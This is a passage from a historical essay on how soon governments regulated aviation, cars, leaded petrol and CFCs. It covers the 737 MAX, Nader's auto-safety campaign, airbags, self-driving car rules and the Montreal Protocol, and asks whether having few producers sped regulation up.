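In the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to "foster" air commerce as well as regulate it. He had to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and write traffic rules, including safe altitudes. He could mark out airways and equip them with lights and radio, but he could not build airports, which Congress left to cities, as it left docks to ports. He also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes.

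Anyone who flew without the right certificate or broke the traffic rules faced a civil penalty of $500. If the offender owned or commanded the aircraft, the government could seize it to collect the penalty. Federal licensing covered only interstate and foreign commerce, a concession to supporters of states' rights, but everyone who used the airways had to follow the traffic rules.

The rule formally applied to users, because the Act made it illegal to fly an uncertified aircraft in interstate commerce but not to sell one. In practice it also bound manufacturers, since few customers would buy a plane they could not legally fly between states. To certify an aircraft, the Secretary could demand its design, the calculations behind it and details of its materials. He could also accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, a provision that matters for the 737 MAX.

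In *William P MacCracken Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now does this work, dates the first airworthiness inspection to 7 December 1926 and the first regulations to 31 December. William MacCracken wrote the regulations, based on conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers. He was a Chicago lawyer who had written much of the House bill and then became the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch. Pilots had to pass written, flying and medical tests, and those carrying passengers for hire also needed a set number of solo hours.

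By 1927 the new safety standards had made barnstorming nearly impossible, since the ageing Jenny biplanes could rarely meet them. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes the rules to accidents and to complaints from local pilots that barnstormers were stealing their customers. Officials could enforce the rules on many small operators partly because a plane is hard to hide, since people see it land and it needs fuel and a field. A pharmacy copying a weight-loss drug is much harder to spot.

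### Counting from commercial service

The American lag depends heavily on the starting date.

| Counting from | Date | Years to the Air Commerce Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Wrights' first flight | 1903 | 22 |
| First death in a powered aircraft | 1908 | 18 |
| First American sales of aircraft | 1909 | 17 |
| First scheduled airline, across Tampa Bay | 1914 | 12 |
| Surplus planes and barnstorming | 1919 | 7 |
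| Regular passenger service on Western Air Express | 23 May 1926 | None: the Act came three days earlier |

The Tampa airline carried about 1,200 passengers and closed after four months, so 1914 is a poor starting date for an industry. The last row comes from RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020), which describes Western as one of the first American airlines with regular passenger service. Counting from that row's date, airlines had rules almost from the start. But thousands of Americans had already paid to fly with barnstormers, so 1919 seems the fairest date for measuring how long the government left paying passengers unprotected.

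Britain moved faster. It allowed civilian flying again from 1 May 1919, under regulations that required registration, licensed crews, and airworthiness certificates for aircraft carrying paying passengers. The first daily airline service between London and Paris began that August. In October governments signed the Paris Convention, which recognised each country's sovereignty over its airspace and required certificates for aircraft and crews on international flights. Britain's Air Navigation Act of 1920 gave ministers the power to carry out the Convention, which came into force in 1922. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

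The number of makers cannot explain this seven-year gap. Like the United States, Britain had many wartime manufacturers, a large surplus of planes and pilots selling joyrides. But German air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war, so the government already saw civilian aircraft as a security matter. Britain also had an Air Ministry, set up in 1918, and no state governments to argue with. A pilot leaving London could be in another country within two hours, so international rules were more urgent there than in the American interior.

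### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes were in airspace where controllers did not separate traffic and pilots had to watch for one another. Both airlines and both aircraft held federal certificates. The weakness was in air traffic control, which had too little radar and money for the growing number of flights, and in the division of the airspace between civil and military authorities.

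Congress first provided more money and a temporary board to modernise the system. Two collisions between airliners and military jets in April and May 1958 killed another 61 people, and Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958. It created the Federal Aviation Agency, which took over air traffic control for civil and military flights and the power to write safety rules. The agency became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, when it joined the new Department of Transportation.

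The new law came nearly 26 months after the collision, a far longer wait than after the elixir or thalidomide. Few companies made airliners by then, but they had little to do with the delay. The main dispute was between government departments over who should control airspace.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

By the 2010s Boeing and Airbus made nearly all the world's large airliners. An airline could not fly a new design until the FAA or its European counterpart had certified it, so regulation did not lag behind the technology in the ordinary sense. The 737 MAX shows how an existing rule can weaken when the regulator depends on one of two firms.

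In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo, so it fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled in steep climbs, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive retraining, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator sessions.

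The FAA had long relied on manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf, as the 1926 Act had allowed. For the MAX it used a unit inside Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated to it 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Late in testing Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

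On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the plane keep flying, even though it estimated that December that about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, Europe the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. Airlines were flying 387 of the planes at the time. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020.

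Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and managers who pressure those employees face penalties. The law came nearly 26 months after the first crash, almost exactly the interval between the Grand Canyon collision and the 1958 Act. Twenty-four days before the Lion Air crash, President Donald Trump had signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more, as the industry had wanted.

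This looks like regulatory capture, and having so few firms probably made it worse. The FAA could not easily learn about a modern airliner from anyone except its maker, and a delay at Boeing would have sent orders to its only serious rival. But delegation began when manufacturers were small enough to work in barns, and Europe also relies heavily on manufacturers' own engineers. The more specific failure was that Boeing withheld important information and the FAA did not insist on getting it.

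Having few makers also made enforcement easy once the FAA decided to act, since one order grounded every MAX in the United States. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, the agency capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month, a limit no regulator could enforce on an industry of 50,000 workshops.

### Drones

Consumer drones have one dominant maker and very many pilots. The Chinese company DJI sells most of the consumer drones flown in the United States, and drone registrations there passed one million in January 2018. DJI's Phantom, which went on sale in January 2013, was one of the first cheap drones that a beginner could fly out of the box.

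The first rules applied to the pilots. In January 2015 an off-duty government employee crashed a Phantom drone on the White House grounds, and that December the FAA required owners to register, just under three years after the Phantom went on sale. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, because Congress, persuaded by model-aircraft clubs, had barred the FAA in 2012 from regulating the clubs' members. Congress restored registration within seven months.

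Part 107, the operating rule for commercial drones, took effect in August 2016. Pilots had to pass a test and keep the drone in sight and generally below 400 feet. The rule loosened restrictions, since the FAA had previously treated commercial drone flights as illegal without a special exemption. Like the airlines that wanted the 1926 Act, drone businesses had wanted the rule because they could not grow without it.

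The main rule for producers came later, in January 2021, when the FAA published its remote identification rule. It requires most drones to broadcast their position and an identifying number. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023, though the FAA held off enforcing it against pilots until March 2024. The producer rule was published about eight years after the Phantom first went on sale, compared with three years for registration.

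The delay mattered less because DJI already had some control over its customers. After a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island in September 2017, investigators found the pilot using DJI's sales records and the serial number on a motor lodged in the helicopter. DJI had also voluntarily programmed its drones not to take off near airports and other sensitive sites, a limit that applied to a million pilots. In January 2025 it used a software update to replace most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss.

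In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones to its list of security risks. This blocked approval of new models but left existing ones legal. The government acted on fears of Chinese spying and sabotage, and DJI's size made it an obvious target.

The largest outstanding rule, Part 108, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to help with emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries. Congress ordered the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024, and the agency did so in August 2025. The final version is due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

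The FAA's proposed drone rule would shift responsibility from individual pilots to the companies that run the flights, which are fewer and easier to find. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards instead of going through the FAA's full certification. Private pilots object to a clause that would make some crewed aircraft give way to drones if the aircraft do not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comment on that clause in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

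## Automobiles: rules for drivers in 1901, for manufacturers in 1966

American drivers faced rules in 1901, 65 years before car manufacturers did. By 1966, when the manufacturers' rules arrived, about 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads. The gap was shorter for drones, whose American owners had to register with the government five years before manufacturers faced a rule.

### Early rules for motorists

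*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001) dates the start of commercial car production in the United States to 1895. In 1899 New York police arrested Jacob German for driving an electric taxi at 12 miles an hour. That September another electric taxi killed Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar, the country's first recorded motor vehicle death.

Connecticut passed its speed law in May 1901. According to *Connecticut enacts first speed limit law*, the sponsor wanted limits of 8 miles an hour in cities and 12 outside them, but the legislature chose higher ones. Drivers also had to slow down for horses and stop if one took fright. Today in Connecticut History's *May 21* (2025) gives the rural limit as 15 miles an hour. That year New York became the first state to require licence plates, but owners had to buy a kit or make their own, according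 to The Henry Ford's *New York License Plate, 1901*. The first rules for drivers came six years after the first sales and two years after the first death.

Other states followed slowly. In 1930 a dozen still had no speed limit, and 28 let people drive without a licence.

Manufacturers had few comparable duties. In 1916 New York's highest court held, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, that a carmaker could owe damages to a driver injured by a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Several states required safety glass in the 1930s, but hardly any government paid attention to steering columns, dashboards or door latches, which did much of the damage in crashes. By the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of crash victims, was urging carmakers to pad their dashboards. The first federal safety standards came about thirty years after warnings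 like his and 71 years after first sale.

### From 272 carmakers to three

Many firms made cars in the early years. Klepper counts 69 entrants by 1900 and 82 in 1907 alone. The number of producers reached 272 in 1909, then fell almost every year until 1941, when nine were left. General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler had more than 80 per cent of output from about 1930. Their share of the American market peaked at 94.5 per cent in 1955, according to Klier's *From tail fins to hybrids*.

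| Year | Carmakers | Share of the largest firms | Road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Dozens | Small | 36 |
| 1909 | 272 | GM and Ford: 38% (1911) | 751 (1908) |
| 1941 | 9 | Three firms: over 80% | Nearly 40,000 |
| 1955 | Fewer than ten | Three firms: 94.5% | About 38,000 |
| 1965 | Fewer than ten | Three firms: about 90% | 49,163 |

The early death figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and the 1965 figure from The Public Purpose's *Annual US Street & Highway Fatalities*. Americans also drove far more, so deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, even as total deaths rose. Deaths per 100,000 people hardly changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. A legislator looking at deaths per mile could reasonably think that existing policy was working. That argument weakened from 1962, because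 deaths per mile rose three years in a row.

The industry was thus highly concentrated for about 36 years before Congress regulated the safety of its products. In 1909, when many firms made cars, there were no rules for manufacturers either. If having few firms makes regulation easier, something else outweighed that advantage here for decades.

### Drivers and roads

Rules for manufacturers came much later than rules for drivers, in large part because carmakers helped to define safety as a matter of drivers and roads. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, says the industry spent decades supporting better roads and more skilful drivers while it made cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Road safety campaigns promoted the "three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering. The lawyer Ralph Nader complained that enforcement and education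 were aimed at the motorist, and engineering at the highway.

Carmakers paid for some of the organisations that spread this view. Four car executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937. In 1954 President Eisenhower set up a Committee for Traffic Safety with a letter to Harlow Curtice, the head of GM. Its staff worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but most of their pay came from the Foundation and an insurance industry group. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) takes this account from Nader's book and also prints a reply from the National Safety Council, which Nader had criticised too. The Council said that the money Nader called "powerful support" came to about 6 per cent of its income, and that carmakers employed only 13 of its 201 board members. It had also published material on vehicle design since 1924. Nader probably overstated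 how far the industry controlled the Council. His criticism of the President's committee was better supported, since its first executive director said its members never wanted to talk about the vehicle.

Carmakers also argued that customers did not want safety. In 1956 Ford advertised a package of safety features, Chevrolet outsold it, and people in the trade said that Ford had sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars. Nader answered that Ford's 1956 model had barely changed from the previous year's, while its rivals' models had, and that Ford's own figures showed buyers liked the safety features. Ford dropped the campaign. Because there were only three big carmakers, a decision by one or two of them removed the choice for most buyers.

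The few federal attempts to regulate design were modest. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, proposed safety standards for cars the government bought. The House passed his bill in 1959 and 1962, and according to Nader the industry blocked it in the Senate. It became law in August 1964 only after Roberts agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. The resulting standards covered 17 items, including padded dashboards and safety door latches. Nader said officials had let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers, and had then weakened it. A carmaker that did not want to sell to the government could ignore the standards.

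States had more success with seat belts. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of 1962 models, other states followed, and carmakers made front belts standard nationwide for 1964. The Council's president, Howard Pyle, told the Senate that the state laws were the main reason for the change. Three firms built the same models for every state and were reluctant to make separate versions, so a few legislatures could change nearly every new car.

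### March 1965 to September 1966

On 22 March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in road safety. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labour, testified three days later. He had written an article in 1959 blaming car design for many injuries. Nader had published a similar article the same month and had since worked for Moynihan as a consultant. GM's leaders appeared in July. Under questioning by Senator Robert Kennedy, they said the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research the year before, when it made $1.7 billion in profit.

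That August, Congress passed a small measure asking states to adopt road safety programmes, but negotiators had removed the penalty for states that did not. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, a GM car that he said was prone to slide out of control and roll over, then attacked nearly everyone responsible for road safety. At first it sold only steadily.

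In his State of the Union address in January 1966, President Lyndon Johnson said he would propose road safety legislation, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* soon supported the idea in editorials. On 24 January Commerce Secretary John Connor, a former GM director, told car executives in Detroit that responsible leadership by the industry would reduce the pressure for federal action.

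Nader argued in testimony on 10 February that drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should protect them when they did. The next day he returned to the Senate offices, and a guard became suspicious of two men who asked where he had gone. When Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told the senator that a strong safety bill was virtually certain to pass.

GM had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. The detectives asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. Newspapers and magazines reported this in early March, and on 9 March GM admitted to what it called a "routine investigation". On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before the subcommittee on national television. He said he had not known about the investigation at the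 time. Ribicoff told Nader that $6,700 worth of detective work had turned up nothing against him. The book became a bestseller, and in 1970 GM paid Nader $425,000 to settle his lawsuit.

Johnson had sent Congress his bill on 2 March. It allowed but did not require the Commerce Secretary to set standards for new cars. Ribicoff objected, and the Senate Commerce Committee added a requirement for interim standards by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Carmakers asked Congress to make the government work through a commission of the states. The Justice Department replied that this would leave the timing of new safety devices largely to the industry, and the Senate rejected the idea.

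The Senate passed the bill on 24 June by 76 votes to none, after six hours of debate on it and a companion road safety bill. The House passed its own version on 17 August, also without opposition, and approved the final text by 365 to none. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September. At the signing, he noted that 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend, while 614 people had died on American roads (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966).

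The Act banned the sale of new cars that did not meet federal standards, allowed officials to inspect factories, and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards appeared in early 1967, and most applied to cars built from January 1968. The trade paper *Automotive News* said the law had stripped the industry of its freedom, but a Ford vice-president who had spoken for the carmakers called it "constructive legislation".

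Six months passed between the reports about the detectives and the signing, about as long as for medicines. But the trigger was a scandal over how a company treated a critic, when more than 100 people a day were already dying on the roads. Those deaths had never caused the kind of alarm that the elixir did, because they came one or two at a time in different places. Having few makers helped at this point, because GM was the largest company in the industry, its president could be summoned, and its behaviour discredited all the others.

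Congress might have passed some kind of law without the scandal. Johnson had already promised one, deaths per mile were rising, and the 1964 election had given Democrats their largest House majority since 1936. The scandal more likely made the law stricter and the vote unanimous. The case fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics well, with Nader and Ribicoff as the entrepreneurs.

The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) cites an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. That seems too high, because deaths per mile had already halved between 1940 and 1962, before those changes.

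### The agreement on pollution controls

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust helped form the smog in Los Angeles. The carmakers responded with a joint research programme and in 1955 agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing on this equipment, so that no company would install a device before the others were ready.

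A 1960 California law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two workable devices. According to the government, the carmakers agreed to tell California that they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent companies, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months the carmakers announced that they could meet that deadline with their own systems.

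While the regulator depended on a few carmakers for information about what was possible, those companies could set the pace. Once more firms, from outside the group and with something to sell, gave a different answer, the carmakers quickly found a solution. The FAA had no such outside source on the 737 MAX.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969. They admitted nothing, but agreed not to conspire to delay pollution controls and to license their existing patents without royalties. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the joint programme had slowed the work or, as the companies maintained, helped it by sharing the results. Congress had authorised federal exhaust standards in 1965, and they applied from the 1968 models, about sixteen years after Haagen-Smit's findings.

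### Airbags

The 1966 Act gave the government power over manufacturers, but using that power could still take decades. Most Americans did not wear seat belts, so in July 1969 the new safety agency, soon renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed to require restraints that worked without any action by the occupants. Airbags were the leading candidate.

NHTSA adopted a requirement in 1970 and then postponed it. Carmakers sued over the details of the crash tests and lobbied the White House. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, telling President Richard Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money". As an interim measure, NHTSA let manufacturers fit a system that stopped the car from starting until the front occupants had buckled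 up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. The system's unpopularity made every later proposal harder to adopt and suggests that the industry was not the only obstacle.

A transportation secretary suspended the airbag plan in 1976, and his successor under President Jimmy Carter revived it in 1977, with the first cars due to comply in the 1982 model year. By 1981 car sales had slumped, and GM urged the White House budget office to eliminate the requirement. The Reagan administration repealed it that October. NHTSA reasoned that most manufacturers planned to meet it by installing automatic seat belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives.

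State Farm and other insurers sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The decision still applies to agencies of every kind, so a new administration must give good reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one.

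The 1984 replacement rule phased in automatic restraints between the 1987 and 1990 models, but it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required seat belt use by April 1989. Carmakers then paid for a campaign to persuade states to pass such laws. They wanted a rule for car users to escape one for manufacturers, much as they had once promoted driver education. Too few states met the conditions, so the requirement stood. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

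The final requirement came 28 years after the proposal. Some of the industry's doubts were justified. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 200 people, many of them children, in crashes they could otherwise have survived. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, well below the yearly rate it predicted in the 1970s, partly because far more people now wear belts. Without the insurers, which were large, organised and stood to pay for the injuries, the 1981 repeal might well have lasted. This suggests that safety advocates facing a concentrated industry may do best when another concentrated industry supports them.

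### Driver-assistance and self-driving cars

In October 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The first known American death in a car using it came in May 2016. Five years later, in June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The order is binding on producers but sets no standard for how well the systems must drive.

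NHTSA could issue the order without a new law because the 1966 Act already let it demand information and pursue defects. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update. Because one company made all the cars and had a live connection to each, it could send the update without waiting for owners to visit a garage. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in 2024.

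Having few firms to oversee also helped officials in the case of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California accused Cruise of withholding video and suspended its permit within weeks. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for omitting the dragging from a crash report required by the 2021 order, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

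States wrote most of the early rules for driverless cars, starting with Nevada in 2011. These cars don't fit the usual division between rules for users and rules for producers, because there is no motorist to fine. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The industry now wants a federal law. A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 12 to 11 in February 2026, after Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would set safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state laws on self-driving vehicles. An industry group whose members include the robotaxi company Waymo supported the bill, and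 unions opposed it. Representative Gus Bilirakis argued that the cars would save lives because human error causes most crashes. Carmakers in the 1950s made much the same claim about drivers to argue against rules for cars.

Legislation on self-driving trucks made more progress. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that covers self-driving commercial vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard. Manufacturers would then have to present a "safety case", a documented argument that the truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The bill would also give a stronger legal basis to the crash reporting that NHTSA's order now requires. Vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly children would still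 need a human operator aboard.

The administration is loosening some rules while it drafts others. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The US Department of Transportation promises the first federal standards for how competently automated vehicles drive in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, dated 3 September 2026. In October, Aued (2026) wrote in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states were still filling the gap in federal rules. Waymo had begun charging passengers in Phoenix nearly eight years earlier, in December 2018.

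## Chemicals: leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the development of two chemical products that governments later banned. Tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. DuPont and 3M developed a third family, the PFAS or "forever chemicals", which make pans non-stick and carpets stain-resistant. Only a handful of American firms made each product. The federal government restricted lead in petrol 49 years after the first deaths, but restricted CFCs in aerosols only four years after the first published warning. Since both products had few makers, something else must explain most of the difference.

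### Leaded petrol

An engine knocks when some of its fuel ignites before the flame reaches it, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Midgley's team found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. Other additives worked too, including ethyl alcohol, but GM's researchers expected to make more money from lead, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. In 1923 Midgley calculated that they could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Alcohol offered no similar profit, because an engine needed much more of it and any distiller could make it.

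Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the federal Public Health Service that the lead additive for petrol was "a serious menace to the public health". Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation, the only American seller of the petrol additive tetraethyl lead until the late 1940s. DuPont, which owned a large share of GM, manufactured most of the additive. That October, workers making it at a Standard refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* reports six deaths there, and 11 more around the same time at GM and DuPont plants.

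New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey quickly banned sales. The lag from first sale to these local bans was under two years, but the bans did not last. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on the danger. Company speakers argued that the deaths were a factory problem that better equipment would solve. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, was more worried about the exhaust. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be burning the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

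Cumming appointed seven scientists to investigate, and they reported in eight months. Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, tested 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and saw no good grounds for a ban. They warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that a short study could not detect, and asked Congress to pay for more research. Congress never did, and Ethyl resumed sales in 1926.

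These deaths were a trigger event that led to no federal law. The victims were factory workers, so their deaths were little evidence of whether motorists were in danger, which was Cumming's question. No federal agency could have banned a fuel in 1925, and Ethyl's pause was voluntary.

For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did nearly all the research on the health effects of leaded petrol. The most important was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant from 1925 until he retired in 1958, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, GM and DuPont. Kehoe argued that everyone's body naturally contains some lead, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that it does no harm below a threshold ordinary people never approach. As a check, he tested villagers in Mexico who lived far from cars and found lead in them too, but they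 were a poor comparison because they ate from lead-glazed pottery. He also insisted that anyone who wanted restrictions should first prove actual harm, which was difficult when scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

Meanwhile, the government relied on a voluntary limit on lead per gallon. In 1959 the Public Health Service let Ethyl raise the limit by a third. The Service's advisers regretted that nobody had carried out the studies the 1926 committee had requested.

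The geochemist Clair Patterson ended this control over the evidence. While measuring the age of the Earth, he kept finding lead contamination in his samples, so he looked for its source. In 1965 he calculated that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had shown that lead was common in people and had taken that to mean it was natural.

Patterson's work alone did not lead to regulation. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90 per cent, and the best available device, the catalytic converter, stops working when lead coats it. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it now had a strong interest in removing the additive it had invented. In January 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974. That December it set limits on the average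 lead content of all petrol, this time on health grounds.

Ethyl and other makers sued. By then there were only four makers. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits by five votes to four, ruling that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof that petrol lead had already harmed identifiable people, the reverse of Kehoe's principle. Government surveys then showed that Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. The EPA cut the limit by about 90 per cent from 1986, and Congress banned lead in road fuel from 1 January 1996, nearly 73 years after the first sale.

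### CFCs

CFCs went on sale around 1930. They were non-flammable and not very toxic, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators. Manufacturers later also used them as aerosol propellants, to clean electronics and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. For more than forty years nobody saw any reason to restrict them.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air with an instrument he had invented, and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory in *Nature* of what would happen to them. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so winds eventually carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being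 used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes skin cancer.

About half a dozen American companies made CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. DuPont and other chemical companies contributed $3–5 million to university research on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. DuPont asked officials to wait two or three years for the results and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

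Aerosols accounted for over half of American use of the two main CFCs. In 1975, before any federal ban, the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Alternatives such as butane and simple pumps were cheap and already available. In 1978, four years after the *Nature* paper, the EPA and the FDA banned nearly all aerosol uses.

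Refrigerators, air conditioners and foams were harder to change. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the rules to them, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the plan. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration dropped the proposal. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, shows how much of the aerosol ban's effect had disappeared by 1987. Reporting companies made 812,522 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974, fewer than 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987.

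In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In 1986 EPA officials began to say that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and that September DuPont announced that it supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production at 1986 levels from July 1989 and required cuts to 80 per cent of that level by 1993 and 50 per cent by 1998.

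The treaty limited each country's production and consumption because, as McDonald explains, the end-users were so widely dispersed that officials could hardly monitor them. Production was a choke point, since controlling the few firms that made CFCs would control the supply to everyone else. Staff at the FTC Bureau of Economics described in 1988 how the EPA would enforce the limits in the United States by dividing tradable permits among five producers and several importers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still lists the starting allowances, which for one common CFC were 32.1 million kilograms for DuPont and 22.7 million for Allied-Signal.

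### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had fought the restrictions for twelve years, and when it changed its position in 1986, it broke the industry's united opposition. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company was mainly pursuing its commercial interests. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only large companies with strong research departments could make them. But nobody would pay that price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also preferred an international treaty to a strict American law, which would have left its European rivals free to keep selling CFCs.

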